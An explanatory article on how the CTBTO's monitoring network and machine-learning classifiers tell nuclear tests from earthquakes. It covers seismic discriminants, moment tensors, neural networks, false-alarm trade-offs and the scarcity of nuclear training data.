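# The Limits of AI in Detecting Nuclear Tests: False Alarms, Scarce Data and Concealment

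## How is the world watched for nuclear tests, and what does AI do in it?

Nuclear test monitoring is the continuous search for signs of a nuclear explosion anywhere on Earth. Governments do it with their own sensors and satellites. The CTBTO, an international organisation in Vienna, does it on behalf of nearly every country, with a worldwide network of stations that record shaking of the ground, sound in water and air, and traces of radioactivity. Almost everything the stations record comes from other sources, such as earthquakes, quarry blasts, volcanoes and nuclear reactors, so most of the work is finding the rare event that might be a bomb.

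Machine learning, the branch of AI in which software derives its rules from examples, now helps with some of this sorting. There are plenty of earthquakes to train it on but far fewer nuclear tests, and very few recent ones. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, told the UN General Assembly at the end of August 2026 that there had been more than 2,000 test explosions since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). A model trained on so few tests may label a mine blast as a nuclear test. It may also miss a real test, an error that a state testing in secret would try to cause.

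### What the treaty bans, and who judges a suspicious event

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened for signature on 24 September 1996. It bans all nuclear explosions, military or otherwise, whether underground, underwater, in the air or anywhere else. The ban covers explosions of any size, according to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025).

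The treaty is not yet in force, because it must first be ratified by 44 named states that took part in the final negotiations in 1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors at about that time. By July 2026 it had 188 signatories and 179 ratifications, but nine of the required 44 ratifications were still missing, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023. The nine ratifications were still missing in mid-November 2026, when Floyd gave an interview to the Russian daily Коммерсантъ, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). He described an exercise in Namibia where some 250 experts were rehearsing on-site inspections,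 which can take place only once the treaty is in force.

The CTBTO is still formally a preparatory commission with a technical secretariat. It runs the monitoring provisionally, as if the treaty were in force, and shares the data with the states that have signed. *Beyond the bomb* (Oleson, 2015) points out that North Korea's tests did not count as treaty violations because the treaty was not in force.

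Even with the treaty in force, the CTBTO would not announce that a country had tested a bomb. Osugi (2026) writes in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, a commentary from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, that the treaty's protocol leaves the final judgement on any event to the member states. The CTBTO's analysis office, the International Data Centre (IDC), only screens out events that look natural. Randy Bell, its director at the time, told Oleson, "We don't decide whether an event is nuclear or non-nuclear in nature."

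There are practical reasons for this arrangement. Some governments have intelligence and denser national networks that the CTBTO lacks, and Terry Wallace, a seismologist at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, told Oleson that these countries will always consult their own sources first. Accusing a country of cheating is also a political act, and William Potter, who directs a non-proliferation research centre in California, attributed the credibility of the organisation's data partly to its technical rather than political character. A machine-learning model's output, however confident, therefore reaches a government as one piece of evidence among several.

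### Four kinds of sensor

The International Monitoring System (IMS) will consist of 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries when it is complete. At the end of 2025, 293 of the stations were certified, meaning that they met the CTBTO's technical requirements. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) breaks them down by type:

| Type of station | What it senses | Planned | Certified, end of 2025 |
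| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Primary seismic | Ground motion, with data sent continuously | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | Ground motion, with data sent on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Sound in the air, too low for people to hear | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive dust and, at 40 of the stations, radioactive gas | 80 | 73 |

Certified stations don't always deliver their data. In 2024 the average share of data that arrived was about 98% for the infrasound network but only 88% for the primary seismic stations and 84% for the auxiliary ones, according to the CTBTO background document. The hydroacoustic network was fully certified for years while a broken cable off Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean, left a gap in its coverage. The CTBTO did not report full coverage of the oceans until July 2026, in *HA08 North repaired*.

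Seismic stations matter most for detecting a secret test. Every nuclear explosion since 1980 has taken place underground, and a secret one probably would too, since an explosion in the air or the sea produces loud signals and a great deal of radioactivity. Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012) give this reasoning in *CTBTO*, a manual chapter written largely by the organisation's staff. Some stations measure motion in three directions at a single site. Others, including 30 of the 50 primary stations, are arrays, which are groups of seismometers spread over several kilometres. A passing wave reaches each instrument at a slightly different time, and software can use those delays to work out the direction the wave came from. It can also line up the recordings and add them together, which strengthens the signal relative to the background noise.

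Eleven hydroacoustic stations are enough to monitor all the oceans because sound travels very efficiently through a layer of water about a kilometre down. Six use underwater microphones. The other five use seismometers on steep-sided islands, where the sound turns into ground vibration when it hits the slope. The island stations are cheaper but worse at identifying explosions.

Infrasound stations use arrays of four to 15 sensitive barometers to measure tiny changes in air pressure at frequencies between 0.02 and 4 hertz. Infrasound can circle the globe in about 40 hours. It might be the only one of the three wave-based methods to pick up a clear signal from a test above ground.

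Radionuclide stations draw in air, collect the dust and look for gamma rays from particular radioactive isotopes. Some also sample radioxenon, the radioactive forms of xenon gas. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so it can escape from an underground explosion when most other products stay trapped in the rock. By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had installed 32 of the 40 planned gas systems and certified 26. Only radionuclide monitoring can show that an explosion was nuclear, since seismic, underwater and airborne waves carry no trace of fission. It is also slow, because the wind has to bring the evidence to a station. After North Korea's test of 12 February 2013, states had the first IMS data within hours, but the station at Takasaki in Japan didn't detect the xenon until weeks later. Reactors and medical isotope plants also release radioxenon, so detecting it does not by itself prove that there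 was a nuclear test.

### Waves, magnitude and yield

Underground explosions and earthquakes both send two main kinds of wave through the Earth's interior. P waves, or compressional waves, squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel, as sound does in air. S waves, or shear waves, move the rock from side to side. P waves travel faster, and the delay before the S waves arrive grows with distance, so recordings from a single station are enough to estimate how far away the source was.

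The relative strength of the P and S waves is also a clue to their source. An explosion pushes outward on the rock in every direction, which mostly makes P waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault, which produces strong S waves. Real rock makes this difference less clear, but much of the work on telling explosions from earthquakes starts from it.

Magnitude measures the size of a seismic event from the ground motion at the stations, corrected for distance. The scale is logarithmic, so an increase of one means waves ten times as large. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton is 1,000 tonnes of TNT.

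Converting one into the other is harder than it sounds. Seismologists usually write the relation as

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield)

where a and b come from explosions of known size. The trouble is that they vary from place to place, and Coyne and colleagues name geology and groundwater among the many factors involved. Suppose that b is 0.75 and that a is half a unit higher at one site than at another. Then the same magnitude corresponds to yields that differ by a factor of more than four. An analyst who has no data from past explosions at a site therefore has to give a wide range. The treaty itself makes no provision for calculating yields, as Osugi notes.

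During the negotiations, diplomats and scientists used a one-kiloton explosion as the benchmark for comparing possible designs of the network. Osugi writes that the network can now detect explosions down to half that size, 500 tonnes of TNT, or roughly a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. It should do so anywhere in the world, and it also records much smaller events when a sensitive station is well placed. But the treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, so the network may miss some that are banned. The figure also covers only detection, which is easier than discrimination, or deciding what the event was.

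The IMS detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, according to the CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map*. But North Korea announced those tests itself, so they are weak evidence of whether the IMS would detect a small explosion that a state was trying to hide.

### From a tremor to a bulletin

When the ground shakes in a remote mountain range, the waves reach several primary seismic stations within minutes. These stations send their data to Vienna continuously, where software at the IDC scans each station's stream for bursts that stand out from the background. The software records each burst as a "station detection", with its arrival time, strength, direction and a provisional label such as P or S. It has not yet compared data between stations, and many detections turn out not to belong to any event.

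The next step, association, is to work out which detections at different stations came from the same source. Global Association, the program that has done this at the IDC since the 1990s, divides the Earth into a grid. For each point on the grid, it looks for a detection that could be the first arrival from an event there. Then it searches the other stations for detections whose timing, direction and strength fit the same origin. If enough of them fit, the program declares an event and adjusts its time and place until the predicted arrivals match the observed ones as closely as possible. Association is difficult when many earthquakes happen on the same day, because a detection from one can easily fit the pattern of another.

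The result is an automatic list of events, which the IDC produces in three versions. The first is ready within an hour and uses data from the primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations. It also triggers requests for data from auxiliary seismic stations near the listed events. The second comes within four hours and adds the auxiliary data and infrasound, which travels slowly. The third comes within six hours and adds data that arrived late. According to a conference abstract, *Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (2023), these lists are the first IDC products in which a suspicious explosion would appear.

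Human analysts then check every event on the third list. They remove events that never happened, correct locations and add signals that the software failed to match to an event. Sometimes the software has merged two events into one or split one into two. Analysts also search for events that it missed. Bell put the workload at roughly 100 to 300 new events a day in 2015, and more than 1,000 on some days.

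The remaining events go into the Reviewed Event Bulletin if at least three primary stations recorded them and the measurements have enough combined weight. Analysts keep the weaker ones in a separate, more inclusive list. The bulletin can therefore leave out a real but small explosion that only one or two primary stations recorded.

Finally, the IDC screens the reviewed events and sets aside those that are clearly natural, such as earthquakes far deeper than any drill can reach. If an event remains after screening, the measurements did not rule out an explosion, but that alone does not make it suspicious. Software analyzes radionuclide data separately, and specialists then check the results. Staff use weather models to trace where the air came from and determine whether a radioactive trace could match an event in the seismic bulletin.

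### Where machine learning is at work, and where it is not yet

The clearest use of machine learning in the CTBTO's daily operations is in association, the step that groups signals from different stations into events. Since 2018 analysts have used NET-VISA, a program that calculates the most probable set of events from statistics of past ones, to find events that the standard list missed. In 2025 a working group of the signatory states approved NET-VISA's list as the analysts' new starting point. The program estimates whether, when and where an event took place, but it does not classify the event as a bomb or an earthquake. As Coyne and colleagues described it in 2012, the IDC's screening relied on physical measurements for that, such as depth and the relative strength of different waves.

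Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, is still mostly at the research stage here. Burnaev (2025), who heads an AI centre at the Russian institute Skoltech, gave a keynote on it at the CTBTO's science conference, whose abstract discusses "potential" and "future prospects". The slides, *ML, DL and HPC* (2025), include a neural network that takes an infrasound recording, converted into a picture of its frequencies over time, and estimates the odds that it shows a volcano, an explosion or noise. Another network identifies isotopes from radiation measurements. There is also work on tracing radioactive releases from Fukushima back to their source. These uses are plausible, and some may well enter service, but they are still a long way from being software that analysts depend on every day.

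The IMS has no satellites, so satellite images come from governments and commercial companies. They can show preparations for a test, such as fresh tunnelling at a known test site, or surface damage afterwards. Image-recognition software can compare images taken on different dates and flag changes, so that people don't have to look through all of them. But someone has to know where to look, and an image of disturbed ground does not prove that a nuclear explosion caused it. Images are most useful when the location of a seismic event is already known.

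### Counting a classifier's mistakes

Most research on discrimination uses a classifier, a model that sorts events into categories. Researchers take events whose cause they know and divide them into training data, which the model learns from, and a holdout set, which they use only to test the finished model. Without that separation, a model could score well by memorising the examples.

A typical classifier gives each event a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that an explosion is more likely. Someone then chooses a threshold above which an event counts as an explosion. A false positive is a harmless event that scores above the threshold, and a false negative is an explosion that scores below it. The true positive rate is the share of explosions that the model labels correctly, while the false positive rate is the share of harmless events that it labels as explosions.

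Here are some invented results for a holdout set of 100 explosions and 900 earthquakes:

| Threshold | Explosions caught | Explosions missed | Earthquakes labelled as explosions | True positive rate | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 9 | 60% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 45 | 90% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 98 | 2 | 180 | 98% | 20% |

Every row uses the same model. Lowering the threshold catches more explosions but also produces more false alarms, and no setting avoids both kinds of error. The best setting depends on how much harm a missed explosion or a false alarm would do, which can't be determined from the data.

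Accuracy, the share of all events labelled correctly, can mislead here. At a threshold of 0.5, the model labels 94.5% of the 1,000 events correctly. A program that labelled every event an earthquake would still be 90% accurate, but it would miss every explosion.

For this reason, researchers often report the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. It plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and each row of the table gives one point on it. The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes it as the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen explosion a higher score than a randomly chosen earthquake. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.97.

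The AUC summarizes a model's performance across every threshold, including many that no monitoring agency would accept. An agency that must review hundreds of events a day can only use thresholds where false positives are very rare, and two models with the same high AUC can perform very differently at those thresholds.

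## How does a model tell an explosion from an earthquake?

A classifier can separate explosions from earthquakes only if their seismic waves differ consistently. Seismologists were measuring such differences decades before machine learning reached the field, and they call each measure a discriminant. Some models take discriminants as input. Others extract their own patterns from the raw recording, but those patterns have to come from the same physical differences.

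Besides producing a different mix of P and S waves from an earthquake, an explosion pushes outward and releases its energy almost at once, from a small volume of rock near the surface. An earthquake's slip along a fault takes longer, may extend over kilometres and often happens much deeper. It also pushes on the rock in some directions while pulling on it in others. Each of the main discriminants measures one of these differences.

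### P waves against S waves

An explosion pushes outward, which makes mostly P waves, so its P/S ratio should be higher than an earthquake's. To measure the ratio, an analyst filters the recording to a band of frequencies, such as 2 to 4 hertz, and divides the strength of the P wave by that of the S wave.

*Body-Wave Methods of Distinguishing between Explosions, Collapses, and Earthquakes* (Walter, Dodge and colleagues, 2018) compares a 1982 US nuclear test called Atrisco with a nearby 1993 earthquake in Nevada. Both had a magnitude of 5.7. At a station in Utah about 300 km away, the earthquake's S waves were strong, while those from the test did not show up in the same part of the recording. P/S ratios at a single station in northeast China also separated all six North Korean tests from earthquakes in the region.

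Both Nevada events were large. To illustrate what happens with smaller ones, suppose the background noise at a station has a strength of 50 units. Signal and noise add by energy, so a wave of strength A registers as √(A² + 50²).

| Event | P wave | S wave | P/S without noise | P/S with noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large explosion | 400 | 200 | 2.0 | 1.96 |
| Large earthquake | 150 | 600 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
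| Small explosion | 40 | 20 | 2.0 | 1.19 |
| Small earthquake | 15 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

The small events have waves a tenth as strong, a difference of one unit of magnitude. Without noise, the explosion's ratio is eight times the earthquake's at either size. With noise, it is about seven times as high for the large pair but less than twice as high for the small pair, because noise moves every ratio closer to 1. A threshold of 1 would still sort all four events correctly, but with little room for any other error.

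The rock that the waves pass through can cause such errors. If it weakens S waves five times as much as P waves, the large earthquake's ratio rises from 0.25 to 1.25, which puts it on the explosion side of the threshold. Seismologists correct for this with models of how waves fade in each region. The corrections have limits, and Walter and colleagues left out earthquakes whose waves had crossed the oceanic crust of the Sea of Japan, which can block S waves.

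The method also usually needs a station within about 2,000 km, since S waves rarely show up farther away. *Teleseismic Discrimination Using Deep Learning* (Arora and Le Bras, 2022) cites a calculation that the complete IMS would have a station within 2,000 km of 90% of the world's land, but within 200 km of only 10%.

The theory is also incomplete. An ideal explosion would make no S waves, but real ones do, and nobody can yet reliably predict how strong those waves will be. Heavily instrumented chemical explosions in Nevada suggest that the blast sets off movement along existing cracks in the rock, and that some P waves turn into S waves when they scatter off uneven ground near the source. The P/S ratio has worked very well in practice, but Walter and colleagues mention isolated failures, including some Soviet tests.

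Some seismic events are neither explosions nor earthquakes. Eight and a half minutes after North Korea's September 2017 test, the ground shook again, apparently because the cavity left by the bomb had collapsed. This event had a P/S ratio like an earthquake's. Walter and colleagues could distinguish it from both explosions and earthquakes only by also measuring the strength of its low-frequency S waves relative to its high-frequency ones.

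### Surface waves, depth and first motion

A seismic event sends body waves through the Earth's interior and slower, long-period waves along the surface, typically with periods of around 20 seconds. A fault slipping over several kilometres generates surface waves much more efficiently than a compact explosion does. Seismologists therefore calculate two magnitudes for each event, mb from the body waves and Ms from the surface waves, and look at the difference.

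The IDC has a fixed rule for this, which Alvizuri, Kvaerna and Dando (2023), in *Seismic source characterization and screening for three mining events*, applied to recent cases. The IDC screens an event out as natural if

mb − Ms + 1.96σ < 0.64

where σ is the uncertainty of the measured difference. The term 1.96σ is a safety margin, so that a small measurement error doesn't remove a real explosion from the list. Atrisco had an mb of 5.7 and an Ms of 4.2. The difference of 1.5 is far above 0.64, and the rule would rightly have kept it.

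Of the three mining events, the rule screened out only one, a 2022 event in northwest Russia whose magnitudes of 4.0 and 3.6 were close enough together. For a 2020 event at an iron mine in Kiruna, Sweden, the magnitudes differed by at least 0.8, so the rule could not exclude an explosion. The event in Tennessee had no surface-wave magnitude, so the formula could not be applied.

The usual problem with small events is that their surface waves tend to disappear into the noise below a magnitude of roughly 3.5. Even among the events that the IDC records, the rule screens out only about 40%, according to *Calculating Full Moment Tensor Solutions using Earthquake and Announced Nuclear Test Datasets* (Ogden, Selby and colleagues, 2025). Most of the other 60% are presumably earthquakes too, but this measurement can't rule out explosions among them.

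Depth can rule out an explosion if the event is deep, but a shallow event could be a bomb, a mine collapse or an earthquake. Depth is also hardest to measure near the surface, because one of the best clues is the P wave's echo off the ground above the source, and for a shallow event the echo arrives at almost the same time as the original wave. Ogden and colleagues showed that two small earthquakes in China were slips along a fault, but could not determine their depths well.

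First-motion polarity is the direction the ground moves when the first P wave arrives. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so every station should record an upward first motion. An earthquake should produce upward motion at some stations and downward motion at others. For North Korea's 2017 test, Alvizuri and colleagues show 11 upward first motions and no downward ones. But the first motion is often tiny, and noise easily hides it in a small event. A few stations on the same side of an earthquake may also all record upward motion, as they would for an explosion.

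Combining discriminants helps less when they fail on the same earthquakes. In a shallow thrust earthquake, one block of rock rides up over another. Distant stations record waves that left the source steeply downward, and nearly all of these can begin with a push, as they do in an explosion. Ogden and colleagues point out that these earthquakes can also have an explosion-like difference between mb and Ms. An analyst or a model that treated the two results as independent evidence would be too confident that the event was an explosion.

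### The moment tensor

A moment tensor describes the forces at the source with a three-by-three table of numbers. The table is symmetric, so only six of the nine numbers are independent. The three on the diagonal represent pushing or pulling along the north–south, east–west and vertical axes.

For an ideal explosion, the diagonal entries are 1, 1 and 1, multiplied by the size of the event, and all the others are zero. For slip along a fault, the diagonal adds up to zero because the rock moves without gaining or losing volume. For a collapse, the sum is negative. Walter and colleagues modelled the collapse that followed Atrisco with −1, −1 and −3. One third of the sum is the isotropic part, the push or pull that is equal in all directions, which most clearly marks an explosion.

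Software infers these six numbers from seismic recordings. It calculates the seismogram that each type of force would produce at each station, given a model of the rock in between, and then finds the mixture that best fits the recordings. In *Identifying isotropic events using a regional moment tensor inversion*, Ford, Dreger and Walter (2009) did this for 17 explosions at the Nevada Test Site and for 12 earthquakes and three collapses in the surrounding region, and the results separated the three types of event. Ogden and colleagues got a similar result for North Korea. The isotropic part made up at least half of the solution for each of the country's six tests, while five small earthquakes in the region came out mainly as fault slip.

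Their work on the 2017 collapse is less reassuring. With their best settings, the solution looked like a closing crack, as a collapse should. When they reused the timing corrections from the explosion, it looked like fault slip. When they changed the frequency band instead, it looked like an explosion. The fault-slip solution fitted the recordings badly, at 18%, so an analyst would have had reason to doubt it. The explosion solution had a fit of 46%, which was lower than the best but which they called "not unreasonable".

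Surface waves from a shallow source carry too little information to determine all six numbers. Two of them have almost no effect on the recordings, and others can be measured only in combination. Like the surface-wave magnitude, the method also becomes difficult to use below about magnitude 3.5.

### A convolutional network, step by step

A neural network can skip these calculations and work from the recording itself. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, tried this in 2017. In *Nuclear Explosion Monitoring with Machine Learning*, Magana-Zook used a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which processes data in order and carries information forward from earlier steps. Its input was a spectrogram, a picture of how a recording's frequencies change over time. The model was 98% accurate, with a true positive rate of 97.46%. If that rate refers to explosions, the model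 missed about one explosion in 40. Magana-Zook called the mislabelling of explosions as earthquakes "problematic" and judged the model not accurate enough for millions of recordings a day.

Barama and Williams (2020) described a different design, a ten-layer convolutional neural network, in *Machine Learning Methods to Catalog Nuclear Sources From Diverse, Widely Distributed Sensors*. A fuller version, which Barama and colleagues published in 2023, classifies each recording as an earthquake, a nuclear explosion or noise.

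The input is a stretch of seismogram around the arrival of the P wave. Barama and Williams used only P waves because analysts often cannot find an S wave to mark in recordings of nuclear explosions. This lets the model use many more recordings but gives up the P/S ratio, one of the best discriminants. The network must therefore rely on features of the P wave itself, such as how abruptly it starts, which frequencies it contains and how quickly it dies away.

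Before training, a filter removes weak signals. In the 2020 version, it kept a signal only if the P wave's average energy was at least five times that of the noise. Both small events in the table above would fail this test. The filter makes the training data cleaner, but a secret nuclear test would probably produce the kind of faint signal it discards.

The recording then passes through the convolutional layers. Each layer contains filters, which are short lists of numbers called weights. The network slides each filter along the recording, multiplying the samples at each position by the weights and adding up the results. For example, a filter with the weights −1 and +1 turns the signal 0, 0, 6, 5, 3 into 0, 6, −1, −2, with a peak where the signal jumps. It turns a steadily climbing signal, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, into 1, 1, 1, 1. Even this simple filter picks out a real difference, since a clear explosion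 signal often starts with a spike while an earthquake's builds up more slowly. In a real network the filters are longer, and training sets their weights. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones, so they respond to longer and more complicated patterns.

At the end, the network produces one number for each class. A standard way to turn these numbers into scores that add up to 1 is to raise e, about 2.718, to the power of each number and divide by the total. If the numbers are 2 for a nuclear explosion, 1 for an earthquake and 0 for noise, the scores are 67%, 24% and 9%. Of the events that score 67% for a nuclear explosion, more or fewer than 67% may be nuclear explosions, so the scores can't be read directly as probabilities. The network also has no class for a mine collapse or a chemical blast, so it has to put these into one of its three classes.

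Training starts with roughly random weights. The network classifies a batch of labelled recordings, and an algorithm compares its scores with the right answers and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. One pass through all the training data is an epoch. The researchers periodically test the network on validation data, which they use to choose settings and decide when to stop training, but not to adjust the weights. Barama and Williams report that accuracy on these data rose above 95% after a few epochs. The 2023 version also passed 95% on its validation set.

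The 2020 training set contained 149,326 recordings of earthquakes and only 3,523 of nuclear explosions. In a validation set with the same proportions, leaving noise aside, a program that labeled every recording an earthquake would be 97.7% accurate. Many stations also record the same explosion. If some of those recordings are in the training data and others in the validation data, part of the network's reported accuracy may come from having trained on the same explosion.

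In the 2023 study, Barama and colleagues checked the network more strictly by using North Korea's nuclear tests as a holdout set, so that the region and the combinations of source and station were new to it. They also tried it on chemical explosions from Nevada to see whether these could stand in for nuclear tests, which are scarce.

In a follow-up, *Global and Regional Explosion Discrimination*, Barama and Kong (2025) divided the data by source location or nuclear test, so that records of one explosion could not appear in both the training and test data. They adapted the global model to stations between 5 and 20 degrees from the source (roughly 550 to 2,200 km) and trained it on equal numbers of earthquake and nuclear records. Accuracy was around 90%. The drop from 95% may come from the stricter division, the greater variation in recordings at shorter distances, or both. Barama and Kong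 also gave the model classic seismological measurements, including first-motion polarity and the rate at which the P wave fades, which made it slightly more robust.

### Listening from thousands of kilometres away

Few IMS stations are close to any given spot, so a global monitor needs methods that work at long range. Arora and Le Bras, both affiliated with the CTBTO, trained a network on teleseismic recordings, which come from more than about 2,000 km away. They collected 7,608 recordings, each 90 seconds long, from public archives, with equal numbers of earthquakes and explosions in every distance range. The network combined a convolutional layer with LSTM layers and did better on the raw waveform than on a spectrogram.

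The network classified 89% of the test recordings correctly, with an AUC of 0.95. A simple statistical model that used only the onset time and the dominant frequency got 70% right. Guessing would give 50% with balanced classes, so the network was clearly using information in P waves that had crossed a large part of the planet. Accuracy was about 90% for magnitudes between 3.5 and 4. It was much lower between 3 and 3.5, but less than 1% of the data fell in that range, too little to train or evaluate the network there. Arora and Le Bras show one explosion of magnitude 3.2, recorded some 8,000 km away, whose signal is invisible to the eye.

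Arora and Le Bras then ran the model on rockbursts, in which highly stressed rock in a mine or tunnel suddenly breaks apart. It labelled 95.8% of them as explosions, and they counted these answers as correct because, they argued, a rockburst releases energy in a similar way to an explosion. This is fair when testing whether the model learned the physics of the source, but for a treaty monitor those answers would be false positives.

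### A statistical method without a neural network

A team led by Mark Hoggard, an Earth scientist at the Australian National University, went back to the moment tensor in *Seismic moment tensor classification using elliptical distribution functions on the hypersphere* (2024). The team used explicit statistics instead of the learned filters that Barama and colleagues use.

Hoggard and colleagues scale the six independent numbers of each moment tensor to remove the event's size and leave only the type of source. Each event then becomes a point on the surface of a sphere in six-dimensional space, with explosions gathered in one area and earthquakes in another. Earlier methods assumed that each group spread out evenly from its centre, but Hoggard and colleagues found that the groups are stretched, more like ovals. A point some distance from the centre may well belong to the group if it lies along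 the oval's long axis, while a nearer point off to the side may not.

To classify a new event, the method applies Bayes' rule:

probability of explosion = (E × p) / (E × p + Q × (1 − p))

Here E measures how densely known explosions cluster around that point, Q does the same for earthquakes, and p is the probability of an explosion before looking at the data. If explosions are 20 times as dense as earthquakes there and p is one half, the probability of an explosion rises to about 95%. An analyst can see where the point lies and which known events are near it. That is much harder with a neural network, since even a compact one like Arora and Le Bras's has almost 97,000 adjustable numbers.

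The method correctly classified 99% of explosions and 98% of earthquakes in the western United States, so it mistook about one earthquake in 50 for an explosion. It misclassified two of the 140 explosions, a 1983 nuclear test called Crowdie and a 2018 chemical explosion in a deep borehole. The 140 are probably the 130 nuclear and ten chemical explosions described in the Seismological Society of America's *"Beach Ball" Representations Calculated for U.S. Underground Nuclear Tests Can Aid Monitoring* (2021). Hoggard said in a press release on Newswise that the previous success rate on the same explosions was 82%. That would be about 25 misses.

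The method also identified all six North Korean tests. That is encouraging because they took place far from the events in the US catalogues, but six is a small number. A method that caught only 61% of explosions would still identify all six about one time in 20. The P/S ratios of Walter and colleagues had already separated all six tests from earthquakes. Hoggard told Eos, a magazine for Earth scientists, that previous methods had missed North Korean testing in 2017, but this is true of only some of them. He argues that no single method has been completely successful and that several should be used side by side.

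The new method needs no extra instruments, and Hoggard considers it fast enough to run more or less in real time. Its accuracy depends on the moment tensors that go into it, and it can't place an event on the sphere if the event is too small to give a usable one. Hoggard told Eos that the moment tensors "can have errors", and was recalculating them to see whether the results would improve. Vipul Silwal, an Earth scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Roorkee who did not take part in the study, questioned the labels, because the team had to assume that every event listed as an earthquake was one. Silwal suggested testing the method on simulated events, whose type is certain.

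## How few real tests are there to learn from, and can substitutes fill the gap?

In *Enhancing the Nuclear Explosions Waveform Repository*, Oancea, Kung and colleagues count 2,157 nuclear explosions between 1945 and 2017. Their repository, which the US Department of Defense funds, gathers recordings from archives around the world. By 2025 it had recordings of 1,109 of these explosions, so a model trained on it could learn from only about half of them. It held 147,486 recordings, an average of 133 per explosion, from 330 stations in 75 countries.

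The gaps are mostly due to age. Most tests took place before seismic stations recorded digitally, so many signals exist only as ink or photographic traces on paper, or on old magnetic tape. Someone has to find them, convert them and check the result. This work has expanded the repository, which covered only 677 explosions in 2023. About 87% of the recordings added since then came from one British archive, Blacknest. Pienkowska, Nippress and colleagues (2025) describe a decade of international effort to rescue recordings from the 1950s to the 1980s. They used some of them to study one Soviet test site, Degelen in Kazakhstan, with software that groups similar signals without using labels.

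Records of small explosions are the hardest to find in the archives, and they matter most for catching a secret test. *A New Database of Digitized Regional Seismic Waveforms from Nuclear Explosions* (Richards, Sokolova and colleagues, 2014) focuses mainly on explosions too small to identify reliably from thousands of kilometres away. Only stations in the same region recorded these explosions well, and most of today's stations are too new to have recorded them.

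The recorded explosions also took place at few sites. The Borovoye observatory in Kazakhstan has one of the best long-running archives, with recordings of 711 underground explosions between 1966 and 1996. According to Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Seismic Data of Nuclear Tests*, 521 of them, or 73%, took place at just two sites, Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan and the Nevada Test Site. Only 11 were at Lop Nor, China's test site. The 80 Soviet "peaceful" explosions, set off for purposes such as engineering work, add some variety because they were scattered across the country.

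The only confirmed nuclear explosions of this century are North Korea's six tests between 2006 and 2017, all at the same site. Researchers have little other data showing how a nuclear test looks on modern instruments.

### Forty-two earthquakes for every nuclear recording

Earthquakes keep happening, so training sets contain many recordings of them. In the one Barama and Williams built, earthquake recordings outnumber the 3,523 nuclear ones by 42 to 1. The team had searched for nuclear recordings in Lawrence Livermore's collection, digitised Soviet records, and data from a dense Japanese network and every available station in an international federation of seismic networks.

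When 42 out of 43 recordings are earthquakes, a network can reduce its total error quickly by favoring "earthquake" whenever a signal is unclear. Researchers can correct for this by giving each nuclear recording 42 times as much weight, discarding most of the earthquakes, or adding copies of the nuclear recordings. These methods make the two classes count equally, but they don't give the network any new explosions to learn from.

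Balancing the classes also changes what the scores mean. Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of earthquakes and explosions gives an event a score of 0.9, and that nine out of ten events with that score in a balanced set are explosions. The odds of an explosion are then 9 to 1. If earthquakes outnumber explosions by 42 to 1, the odds fall to 9 to 42, a chance of about 18%. Nuclear tests are far rarer than that in real monitoring.

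### One explosion, many recordings

The 3,523 nuclear recordings outnumber all the nuclear explosions in history, so some must be of the same explosion. This is normal, and it helps because the waves take a different route through the Earth to each station, so a network can learn how the route changes a signal. But all recordings of one explosion share the same bomb, depth and patch of rock. If something about that explosion makes it look like an earthquake, the network may well misclassify many of its recordings.

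Statisticians have a standard formula for how much such clustered data are worth. If there are n explosions with m recordings each, the effective number of independent examples is

effective number = n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the model's errors on two recordings of the same explosion. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the model always gets all of an explosion's recordings right or all of them wrong. Here is what 100 explosions with 50 recordings each would be worth as a test set:

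| Correlation ρ | Recordings | Effective number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 847 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 196 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 100 |

If recordings of the same explosion have a correlation of 0.5, adding 50 more recordings of each explosion would raise the effective sample size from 196 to only 198, while adding 100 more explosions would double it.

Explosions at the same site are not fully independent either, because they share the local geology and their waves take nearly the same route to each station. If most of the explosions that a Canadian station recorded were in Nevada and most of the earthquakes were in Alaska, a network can score well by learning to recognize waves from Nevada. Testing it on more Nevada explosions would not expose the error. Barama and Kong list repeated test locations and burial conditions as a limitation of their data. They split the data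 by source location or test, but that can't add examples from types of rock and burial that no country has tested in.

The researchers also used augmentation, which means making altered copies of the training data. They made three copies of each nuclear recording, shifting the arrival of the P wave by a random amount each time, and ended up with 25,170 training examples of each class. If every nuclear example is one of these copies, there were about 8,400 original nuclear recordings.

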